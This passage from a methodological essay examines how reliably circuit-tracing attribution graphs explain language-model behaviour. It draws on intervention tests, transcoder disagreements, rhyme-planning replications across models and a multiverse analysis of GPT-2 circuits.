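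Researchers may need large intervention strengths for legitimate reasons. A group may contain only some of the features that represent a concept, and the intervention layer cuts off whatever a cross-layer feature writes to later layers. Suppressing the known features by more than their full activation could compensate for what the experiment misses. But researchers might also need large strengths because the account exaggerates the group's role. A researcher who assumes the first explanation whenever a weak intervention fails can keep raising the strength until one succeeds.

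The acronym case shows how this can happen in good faith. Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at −1× had only a minor effect on the answer, but suppressing "say _A" at −5× did have an effect. Ameisen and colleagues point out that "say _A" contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that its influence is indirect. These are sensible reasons to expect a weaker effect, but the result at −1× also suggests that "say _A" alone doesn't matter much in ordinary operation. Readers can weigh this only because the researchers reported both strengths.

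Reporting where the behaviour changes is more informative than reporting one intervention strength that works. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they suppressed its "antonym" features and added "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language. They set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English prompt, which they called an "unnatural strength", but found that the answer changed at about four times that activation in all three languages. The similar crossover points support the claim that the languages share this part of the mechanism, even though the strength is well outside the normal range.

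Searching for settings can greatly change a headline result. In Birardi and Paulo's state-capital swaps, the success rate more than doubled when they counted the best of several settings instead of one fixed setting. Some of the extra successes may reflect real mechanisms that needed the right settings, but the higher rate overstates how well an intervention works when the analyst must choose the settings in advance.

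### Groups and loose predictions

Researchers usually perturb whole supernodes and check whether other supernodes become more or less active. Ameisen and colleagues themselves describe this as "very coarse" validation. Their graphs yield much finer predictions, in principle including how any feature will respond to a change in any other feature at any layer.

A group of features can pass an intervention test even when many of them are irrelevant. If a "Texas" group has six features and one of them causes the whole effect, suppressing the group changes the answer as the account predicts. This result supports the claim that something in the group matters, but it doesn't justify including the other five features. Adding features also tends to make the intervention stronger, so a larger group can be easier to validate than a smaller, more accurate one.

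Perturbing groups of features is still reasonable for many questions. If several features each contribute to the same effect, suppressing them one at a time might change almost nothing and lead the researcher to reject a correct account. Testing the group first and then its members would help, as would comparing the group with another of the same size and total influence that lacks the label.

Descriptions of the outcome can also be loose. On the acronym prompt, the model normally completes with "DAG" (99% probability). When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Group" features at −1×, "say _G" and "say DAG" fell to 0%, and they describe the model as producing other acronyms containing "DA". The top completion, at 85%, was "ADA", which does contain "DA". But the graph had separate features for saying D first and A second, so one would expect the remaining features to favour "DA" followed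 by a different third letter. Completions such as "DAM" (4%) and "DAN" (3%) fit this expectation but were much less likely.

"ADA" doesn't refute the account, since the model may tend to produce it for reasons unrelated to the circuit. The suppression clearly removed the "G", which the "Group" features supply according to the graph. But the result is a success only if the prediction was "an acronym containing DA", not "DA followed by another letter", and the researchers could easily have predicted either before they saw the answer.

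### What the developers did to guard against this

Lindsey and colleagues had less flexibility in the Haiku experiments than they might have had. They fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they couldn't move "Texan cities" to another group after a disappointing result. They also tried to run the validation experiments only after identifying which case studies were interesting, which makes it less likely that they chose the published cases because they passed. They did not formally preregister hypotheses, so readers have to take the order of events on trust, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

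These precautions matter most where the predicted result is specific. With the "Texas" and "California" groups fixed, there aren't many ways to tune an experiment so that it produces "Sacramento". The precautions don't cover the choice of layer and strength, which would need a rule chosen in advance. But anyone who attributes the results to these choices has to explain how they led to five correct capitals and to similar successes in other cases, including the rhyming poems.

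Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether graphs predict intervention effects in general, using the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much its downstream features changed. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. Relatively few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

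This experiment addresses several of the objections above well. The researchers perturbed single features instead of hand-made groups, and they included every feature, not just the ones that made for a good story. They also used the same layer rule throughout, starting at the feature's own layer and ending two layers later. They call this rule arbitrary, but applying one arbitrary rule to every feature is much less of a problem than choosing layers separately for each result.

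The correlation has two limitations as evidence for knock-on effects. First, it includes features inside or just after the three-layer range, where the direct effects are guaranteed or nearly so. Including these features probably raises the correlation. A separate correlation for features further downstream would be better evidence about the multi-step routes that accounts usually describe. Second, the researchers compared only the size of each effect, because influence in the graph has no sign. A feature that promotes another in the graph could suppress it in the original model, and the result would still count as agreement.

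A second check addresses distance directly. It is the comparison described earlier, in which Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way. One measure of the match was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. One layer after the change, they report a similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. (Their more detailed results for the 18-layer model's largest dictionary range from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the type of change.)

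The researchers conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream. The predicted direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, while errors in its size can become "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect that much of the error in size arises because the local replacement model lacks the normalisation that rescales activity at every layer of the original model.

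Accounts are hard to test by intervention because the replacement model is most reliable close to the intervention, where many of the effects are guaranteed anyway. The informative tests measure knock-on effects, which can occur many layers later. The Dallas swaps depend on these long-range effects, and they worked. The evidence suggests that graphs are often right about which features matter and in which direction, but that their predictions about the size of distant effects deserve little confidence.

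### A more precise test on 36+59

Addition makes it easier to see how precise an account is, because an answer can be wrong in a specific way. The account of 36+59 includes one pathway that computes the last digit, in which "_6" and "_9" features activate the lookup features described earlier. It also includes pathways that estimate the size of the sum from features for numbers near 30 and near 59.

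Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features in Haiku to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing a last-digit group weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse. When they suppressed the "_6 + _9" lookup features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model had lost the exact digit but still had an estimate of the sum.

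The individual answers are more informative. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The researchers note that the tens digit did not change and that 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should make it use the 6 twice and answer 92, because 6+6 is 12, but it answered 91. The researchers report both results and warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

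The two answers support the broad account much better than the detailed one. Both were in the nineties, as they should be if a separate pathway supplies the approximate size. If the model had instead picked random two-digit numbers, both would have been in the nineties only about 1% of the time. (A less drastic kind of disruption might also leave the answer near 95, so the real evidence is weaker than this figure suggests.)

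The idea that the model reuses the remaining digit got one answer right out of two. If the last digit had simply changed to one of the other nine at random, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − (8/9)² ≈ 0.21

This is too likely to be strong evidence. The account also never clearly implied 98. Without the 6, the model has only the information that one number ends in 9, which is compatible with any last digit in the answer. If the researchers had published only the first result, it would have seemed to confirm precisely a mechanism that failed on the next try.

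A precise prediction did hold in a related experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. They found the same "_6 + _9" feature active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year 1995. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so its last digit comes from 6 + 9. When they replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

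The account implied that the year's last digit would change to 8 and the rest would stay the same. A random change to the last digit would have given an 8 only one time in nine. The lookup feature had a weak direct effect on the output, and the change came mostly through the features for the sum, so the intervention also tested an indirect effect. It applied an explanation from simple addition problems to a very different kind of text, where the explanation could easily have failed.

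Even so, the result of 1998 doesn't settle every question about the labels. If the two features had meant "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum ends in 8", swapping them would have produced the same year. Only a case like 37+58 can distinguish these labels from the original ones.

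## Contradicted accounts and how failed predictions are explained away

Several kinds of evidence can count against a circuit-tracing account. A graph can contradict what the analyst expected, or a second replacement model can produce a different graph for the same prompt. An experiment can reveal an important step that the graph leaves out, and later researchers can fail to find the same mechanism. Some of these results refute a claim about the original model, while others only show that the claim applies less broadly than someone hoped. In almost every case, a researcher can also keep the account and attribute the result to something else.

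### Planned rhymes in Haiku

The rhyming couplet mentioned earlier is the best-known case of a graph contradicting its makers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected features for the rhyme and features for the topic to combine at the end of the line. Instead, the sound of "grab it" activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline token, and the "rabbit" features promoted the word "rabbit" several tokens later.

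The researchers tested this account in Haiku itself by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened on the newline. Suppression probably couldn't have done much at other tokens, because the planned-word features are active only on the newline. But adding "green" closer to the end of the line could easily have worked, so its failure there supports a special role for the newline.

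The researchers also checked whether the planned word affects the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed the wording to lead up to "habit" instead. This is stronger evidence of planning than a change in the last word alone, because a feature that only helped choose the rhyme would have left the middle of the line unchanged.

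Finally, "rabbit" and "green" features were injected into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This was a risky prediction, because general damage to the model would almost never produce that particular word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, a line would normally end in a rhyme for "light", but with the injection it ended in "verdant green". The 70% figure depends on the scoring, though. One of the "rabbit" lines printed among the successes ends in "hare", which fits the idea that the feature represents the animal but isn't the injected word.

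As with the Dallas swaps, adding a strong feature shows that the newline can control the rhyme, but not how much it normally does. The suppression tests are better evidence of its normal influence, though they come from fewer examples.

This case doesn't show how often graphs surprise the people who make them, since surprising graphs are more likely to become case studies. The failed idea, that Haiku improvises its rhymes, was also only an expectation, so there was no published account to withdraw.

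### Two replacement models, two accounts

A disagreement between replacement models is more worrying, because both graphs claim to describe the same computation. One group of interpretability researchers studied this with a small network that they built by hand, so that they knew its mechanism. It takes four inputs, each either +1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

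e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer combines these results into the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are both 1 and the answer i is 1. If d is true as well, only e is 1, so i is 0. The network needs both layers to get this right.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's activity perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used no second-layer features. Its first layer had eight working features that acted as a lookup table. Four responded to the four inputs with a true answer, and the other four responded to cases where one XOR was false.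 An analyst who traced this CLT would wrongly conclude that the network goes from input to answer in one step, when in fact cutting the connection between the network's two layers breaks the network.

The researchers blame the way the usual CLT penalty counts a feature that writes to several layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length

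√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

Four separate features, each writing one such vector, would have a total length of 4. This calculation leaves out the other parts of the penalty. Training therefore favours one early feature over several later ones, even if the original model computes the later steps separately.

One of the researchers who objected argued that a difference in mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. The original researchers liked the test but replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. I think the objector is right that an undetectable difference would matter little for testing an account, but an intervention between the two layers does detect this one.

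Another critic pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer CLT might be faithful after all. The researchers replied that such a CLT could give the right answers but couldn't show the two steps this network actually takes.

#### The MIT licence

The same researchers found a similar disagreement when they asked why Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the widely used MIT software licence.

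In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The researchers interpreted this to mean that Gemma mostly uses general knowledge of language, with a small memorised correction for the licence. In the CLT graph, the important features get most of their input from the first two layers, where features respond to particular words or are active almost everywhere. This suggests Gemma has simply memorised the text.

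The researchers tested part of the PLT account in Gemma itself. The verb features were active where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features at −0.7× changed "sell" to "selling". It also changed the verb form in a licence the researchers had made up, which Gemma could not have memorised.

So Gemma has a general mechanism for verb forms that the CLT graph doesn't show. The memorisation account could still be partly right, because Gemma might retrieve the idea of selling from memory and use the verb features only to choose the ending. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the PLT could be showing intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take.

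A critic suggested that the case might only show that one CLT missed one feature. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty should cause a CLT to miss middle-layer features, and that they were working on more cases. They also had some broader evidence from GPT-2, where the first layer of their CLT had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained PLTs had similar numbers throughout. This fits their explanation, but a CLT should also have more early features if it is correctly merging repeated copies of the same feature, which is what CLTs are for.

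If the penalty is the cause, changing it should help. The researchers proposed penalising the output to each layer separately but hadn't tried it. Someone who had tried it on Qwen-3 reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The experiment was informal, and the person who ran it thought a further penalty might still work, but the result is some evidence against the proposed cause.

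#### A transcoder that memorised its training data

PLTs are not immune to this problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a single-layer transcoder to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each input. Two features per input are enough, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The transcoder easily found this solution. Olah then repeated one example, whose first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this example and produced its whole output at once. The original function doesn't treat the example specially, so the transcoder had memorised something the original hadn't.

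The sparsity penalty favours memorising the repeated example because that takes one active feature, while handling it normally takes three. An analyst tracing that example would see a single feature connecting all three inputs to all three outputs, and might predict that changing the first input to 0 would reduce all three outputs. In the original function, only the first output would change. An intervention could therefore refute the account even though the transcoder fits the data well.

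Olah largely fixed this by also training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The memorising feature disappeared, but some other features stayed slightly distorted. Olah describes this work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

The MIT licence might be a real example of the same problem. It appears word for word in a great many files, so the CLT could have memorised it even if Gemma relies on general grammar. However, the CLTs in the study of the licence do badly on memorised sequences, which is unexplained. This points the other way, because a transcoder that had memorised a text should reproduce it easily.

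### Steps hidden in the attention patterns

Sometimes an account is wrong mainly because the graph leaves out the step that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and Haiku answered "B". According to the graph, a feature for text following "(B)" was active on the correct answer and promoted the letter B. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Haiku answered B rather than A or C.

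When the researchers looked further, they found three features that seem to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. The researchers suspect that the features draw the model's attention to the right option, but they emphasise how much they still don't understand. The graph couldn't show this step because it takes the attention patterns as given.

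The antonym example described earlier has the same gap. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", its "antonym" features seem to activate "large" mainly by changing attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of "counterexample" to their method and add a dotted line to the diagram to show the missing effect. Without that line, a reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the "antonym" features do little to produce "large".

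In the multiple-choice case, it is fair to call the graph incomplete but not wrong if the analyst claims only that its features contribute to the answer. But analysts usually want to explain why the model chose that answer, and nothing in the graph shows that this explanation is missing. Completeness and replacement scores don't help, because they measure what the transcoder failed to reproduce in the MLP layers, so a graph could score very well on both and still miss the whole decision.

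Constrained patching also keeps attention patterns fixed, so it can miss this too. An analyst who suppressed such a feature might see no effect and take that as confirmation that the feature doesn't matter.

Ameisen and colleagues say they have found many prompts where the fixed attention patterns make their graphs "essentially useless", and that they focused on cases where attention isn't central. This was a sensible way to develop the method, but the success of the published cases is little evidence of how well it works on prompts where the model's answer depends mainly on attention.

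### Do other models plan their rhymes?

The most direct way to challenge the poem account would be to repeat the experiments on Haiku with new poems. Outsiders can't do this because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can explore the published graphs and dispute the labels, but they can't trace a new prompt or run an intervention. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say in *What's the Plan?* that the findings cannot be independently reproduced because the weights are unreleased and the method is so complex. Later studies therefore test whether other models plan their rhymes, and a negative result there doesn't refute the claim about Haiku.

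#### The carrot poem in Gemma

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it met two conditions:

1. It promotes a word that the model will write later.
2. Suppressing it early changes the next token and at least one token on the way to that word, and removes the word itself from the output.

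No feature in the poem met both conditions. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only immediately before Gemma wrote the word. Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma had improvised, combining features for sounds with features for compulsion (as in "had to grab").

The same procedure did find planning in some of Gemma's answers to programming problems. When sorting a list by its second element, for example, Gemma seemed to write a comma because it would need the number 1 later. Because the procedure can detect planning in this model, its negative result for the poem is more convincing. But its conditions are strict, and it would miss a planned word that affected only the middle of the line and not the very next token.

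So the study contradicts the idea that language models in general plan this poem, but not the claim about Haiku, which is a much more capable model.

#### Planning the rhyme without planning the line

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. The paper finds both in a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model activates "accountant" features, which lead it to write "an" instead of "a".

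Couplets gave a different result. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed features for the original rhyme and amplified features for a new one. The larger Qwen-3 models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. The wording of the second line also changed, but the change didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model fill it in while steering towards the new rhyme, the model was no more likely to produce that rhyme with the new wording than with the old.

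The paper describes a circuit much closer to improvisation. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features for "near the end of a line" make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. One of the paper's two authors, Ameisen, was also first author on the original methods paper, so the result can't be put down to hostile critics who didn't want to find planning.

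Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, calling this sort of planning universal after studying 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3. They calculated the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, without using transcoders, then added that difference at the end of a first line. In most cases, the model then produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed.

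The steering test is weak evidence of planning. In most models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. A model that improvised would attend to this word at the end of the second line and use the altered rhyme. Improvisation and planning therefore predict the same result.

Their test of backward planning is better. They removed the last word of the second line and asked each model to complete the line without seeing the first. In all the models, the new word matched the original rhyme more often than chance. Words chosen without regard to the rhyme shouldn't make it more likely, so something must have influenced the earlier words.

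The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B usually matter near the end of the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also reports some features in larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". If models set up their rhymes only a few words ahead, the last few words could reveal the rhyme even though most of the line was unplanned. The tests also differ in sensitivity. In the Qwen-3 study, the model still had the first line in its context and was still being steered, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording.

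#### The newline in 14 models

Haiku represented the planned words at the newline, so tests at that position most closely match the original claim. Maar and colleagues found strong effects there only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families by transplanting activity between poems. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", for example, and replaced its activity at one token with the activity from the same line ending in "fear". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. These are some of the results when they replaced the activity in every layer:

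| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the newline. In that model, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. The percentages are based on five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much too large for the small sample to explain.

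Ma and Rui also trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the activity on the newline. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, these worked clearly better than classifiers trained on the next token. The newline therefore carried information about the rhyme, but changing that information had almost no effect. Someone who saw rhyme features on the newline in a graph of Qwen3-32B could easily give the same account as for Haiku and be wrong. The original account therefore depends more on the interventions on Haiku than on the graph that suggested it.

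These studies are good evidence that the newline mechanism doesn't hold for language models in general. They do make the claim about Haiku slightly more plausible, since at least two open models also use the newline. But most of them test whether a model has prepared a rhyming sound, while Lindsey and colleagues claimed more specifically that Haiku considers particular words.

### Two-step recall and "greater-than"

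The Dallas account has held up better. Anthropic reports using its open-source tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* says that the Gemma circuits look similar to Claude's. This supports extending the account to smaller models. But "look similar" is a loose standard, and researchers who already know the Dallas diagram may well group features to match it. A better test would specify in advance how strong the route through the state must be relative to the shortcut.

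Two accounts of the "greater-than" mechanism in GPT-2 come closer to a direct conflict, because they describe the same behaviour in the same model. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the year-specific features in Goodfire's account to the way sparse transcoders learn. If they are right, the particular years these features represent should change when someone trains a transcoder of a different size or sparsity, while the effects of intervening on GPT-2's own components should stay the same. GPT-2 is small and public, so outsiders can check this.

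### Assumptions that can absorb a failure

Circuit tracing relies on auxiliary assumptions, including that the transcoder has the relevant features, that attention patterns don't matter much, and that the intervention is a reasonable size. When a prediction fails, one of these assumptions is often at fault. Ameisen and colleagues have documented most of these problems themselves, and it would be silly to abandon an account because of a known fault in the method.

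But the explanation for a failure needs to predict something else that could turn out to be false:

| Explanation for the failure | What it should predict |
|---|---|
| The missing step is in an error node | Failures are more common in graphs with more influence from error nodes, and a better transcoder reveals the step |
| The effect works through attention patterns | The effect appears when the patterns can change and disappears when the researcher freezes them |
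| The transcoder lacks the feature | Methods that don't use the transcoder still find the effect |
| An inactive feature matters | The feature is active on a specified comparison prompt, and activating it changes the answer |
| Other components compensated | Those components become more active, and suppressing them too produces the expected effect |
| The steering was too weak or too strong | The effect appears within a range of strengths chosen beforehand |

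A researcher can also decide that a label was wrong, as with the addition features described earlier. That explanation is testable if the new label predicts which other prompts will activate the feature.

#### Poems without planned words

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder might not have captured the features, or that Haiku might not always plan. Haiku could be planning in every poem if the transcoder missed the features, but otherwise planning is just one of the ways it writes poetry.

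Lindsey and colleagues claim only that Haiku "often" activates planned-word features. This is compatible with some poems lacking them, whether because Haiku didn't plan the rhyme or because the transcoder missed the features. But if someone claimed that Haiku always plans its rhymes, they could attribute every poem without these features to the transcoder, and no poem could count against the claim.

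Anthropic could test this explanation fairly easily. The planned-word features are not specific to planning. The "green" feature, for instance, is active on the word "green" in many contexts. So for each poem without a planned word, the researchers could take the word that ended the line and check whether the transcoder has a feature for it in ordinary text. If a line ended in "night" and the transcoder has a "night" feature that was inactive on the newline, it is much harder to argue that the transcoder couldn't represent the plan. (It isn't impossible, since large dictionaries split concepts into narrow features, and the one for planning "night" might be missing.)

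Suppose there were 20 such poems, and the transcoder had a suitable feature for the final word in 17 of them. A missing feature could then plausibly explain at most three of the failures, and the claim that Haiku always plans would be hard to defend. If the transcoder had a suitable feature in only two of the 20, the failures would be very weak evidence about whether Haiku plans.

A second test would avoid the transcoder by using Ma and Rui's method, which replaces all the activity at the newline, including anything a transcoder would miss. If Haiku was planning with features that the transcoder lacks, transplanting this activity from another poem should still change the rhyme. If the transplant worked in poems with planned-word features and failed in the others, the best explanation would be that Haiku plans only some of its rhymes. If it also worked in the others, the result would be harder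 to interpret, because the activity at the newline might carry only the sound of the rhyme and not a particular word.

The injection experiment worked in 70% of cases in a random sample of poems. If only about half of those poems had planned-word features of their own, the injection must have worked in some of the others too. This suggests that Haiku can use a planned word even in poems where the researchers wouldn't have found one, but it doesn't show that Haiku had made a plan that the transcoder missed.

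#### Inactive features and compensation

Explanations based on inactive features or on compensation are the easiest to misuse, because so many components of a model could be responsible. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but Haiku answers a question about a familiar person partly because other features have switched off its "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found the switched-off features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The comparison made the explanation testable because it identified specific features that the researchers could then study.

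Ameisen and colleagues also suggest that initially inactive components could correct for an intervention and reduce its effect. This could well happen, but compensation could explain any experiment in which suppressing a feature does nothing, even if the feature was irrelevant. A researcher who thinks compensation occurred should name the components responsible and suppress them together with the original feature. The combined intervention also needs a control, because suppressing more of the model is more likely to change the answer whatever the mechanism.

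#### Excuses that work in both directions

As in the acronym case, researchers can respond to a weak result by raising the steering strength. If the output then becomes nonsense, they can say the intervention pushed the model too far from its normal activity. Both responses are often reasonable, but together they mean that neither outcome counts against the account.

Nainani and colleagues put nonsense output in a separate "can't say" category, even when it technically meets their conditions for planning, so that a broken output can't count as a success. They then leave these cases out of their statistics. This is a good rule as long as readers also learn how many cases it removed. If 10 interventions support an account, 2 contradict it and 30 produce nonsense, reporting a success rate of 10 out of 12 would be very misleading.

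The same consistency should apply to the other explanations. If researchers dismiss a failure because error nodes carry 40% of the influence in the graph, they should also have less confidence in a success on a similar graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this well in the 36+59 experiment, where they treated the unexplained 91 as a reason to doubt the apparent fit of the 98.

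## Measuring how far conclusions move under other defensible choices

Moving one feature to another supernode, or raising one threshold, can show that a choice matters, but a few hand-picked examples don't show how often other reasonable choices would have led to a different account. Multiverse analysis can measure this. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs the analysis under every combination, and reports how the conclusion varies. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method for psychology in 2016.

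The invented "Texan cities" example is a small multiverse with one choice and three options. One option favours the two-step route and the other two favour the shortcut, so two analysts who picked different options would disagree in two of the three possible pairings.

A real multiverse can have thousands of combinations, or specifications, so researchers often plot them as a specification curve. The upper panel shows each specification's result, sorted by size, and the lower panel marks which options produced it. A reader can see whether, say, every specification that favours the shortcut uses the same dictionary. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published this format in 2020.

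The result depends on which options the researcher lists, and it usually counts every combination equally, although some may be much better than others, so it isn't the probability that a claim is true. A sound conclusion can look fragile if the list includes many poor options, and a real problem can go undetected if the list is too short.

### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a multiverse analysis on GPT-2 small using a standard task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John".

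The nodes of the circuits in this study are GPT-2's own 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and the edges come from the 32,491 connections between these parts, the input and the output. Edge attribution patching estimates how much the output would change if the signal along an edge came from an altered prompt, then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Unlike attribution graphs, these circuits don't use transcoders or require anyone to label features.

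Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score the edges | 7 |
| What to put in place of a removed edge's signal | 7 |
| How to alter the prompt | 4, for the 5 replacement methods that need an altered prompt |
| How to measure a circuit's performance | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompt | 2 |
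| Which prompts to sample | 5 |

The second and third rows give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, so the full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One of the scoring methods crashed in the software library's code, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold for 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced one.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. In the main version, the claim states which layers dominate the circuit and how widely the circuit spreads through the model:

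| Claim | Specifications | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% | 0.169 |
| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% | 0.081 |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 8.7% | 0.008 |
| Late layers, distributed | 489 | 6.5% | 0.004 |
| Early layers, sparse | 477 | 6.3% | 0.004 |
| Middle layers, moderate | 283 | 3.7% | 0.001 |
| Middle layers, sparse | 269 | 3.6% | 0.001 |
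| Middle layers, distributed | 90 | 1.2% | 0.000 |
| Early layers, moderate | 36 | 0.5% | 0.000 |

The main result is the flip rate F, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims. If a claim has share p, the chance that both specifications give that claim is about p². Adding up the last column gives the chance that they agree on any claim:

F ≈ 1 − Σ p² = 1 − 0.268 = 0.732

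Mahale's exact formula excludes pairing a specification with itself, which only affects the fourth decimal place. With nine equally common claims, F would reach its maximum of 1 − 1/9 = 0.889, so the observed rate is high but below the maximum.

The two most common claims place the same behaviour in early layers and in late layers. Redrawing the boundaries between the size classes doesn't reduce the disagreement much, since F stays between 0.70 and 0.77. No single choice explains the disagreement either. If everyone used the same performance measure, F would fall to 0.59, and fixing any other single choice would leave it above 0.70. The choice of prompts to sample makes almost no difference to the claim.

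### How much of this is circuit size?

These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because the specifications produce circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits have 10 edges, and 27% have 10,000, which is nearly a third of all the edges in GPT-2.

Every circuit with 5,000 edges or more gets the same claim. That claim must be "early layers, distributed", because in the published counts no other claim about a distributed circuit is common enough to cover them all. These circuits account for 87% of the cases in which that claim is made, so the contradiction between early and late layers is largely between very large circuits and smaller ones. Both claims could describe one mechanism if its few strongest connections are late and its many weaker ones are early.

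Differences in size also explain much of why the median pair of circuits has an overlap of only 4%. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their overlap can't exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The overlap between circuits of equal size would be more informative.

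Mahale examines how circuit size affects the claims. Among discovered circuits of the same size, F falls to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random sets of edges of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits are more consistent than chance. When size varies, the comparison reverses, with an F of 0.73 for the discovered circuits and 0.68 for the random sets.

The figure of 0.27 has its own problem, which the results for individual sizes make clear:

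| Edges | Specifications | F for discovered circuits | F for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A random set of 1,000 edges or more touches every attention head and MLP layer, so it always leads to the same claim. The largest discovered circuits would therefore agree perfectly even if their edges were chosen at random, and including them lowers the average disagreement. Without the two largest sizes, pairs of equal size disagree about 45% of the time, which is probably the most useful figure for someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

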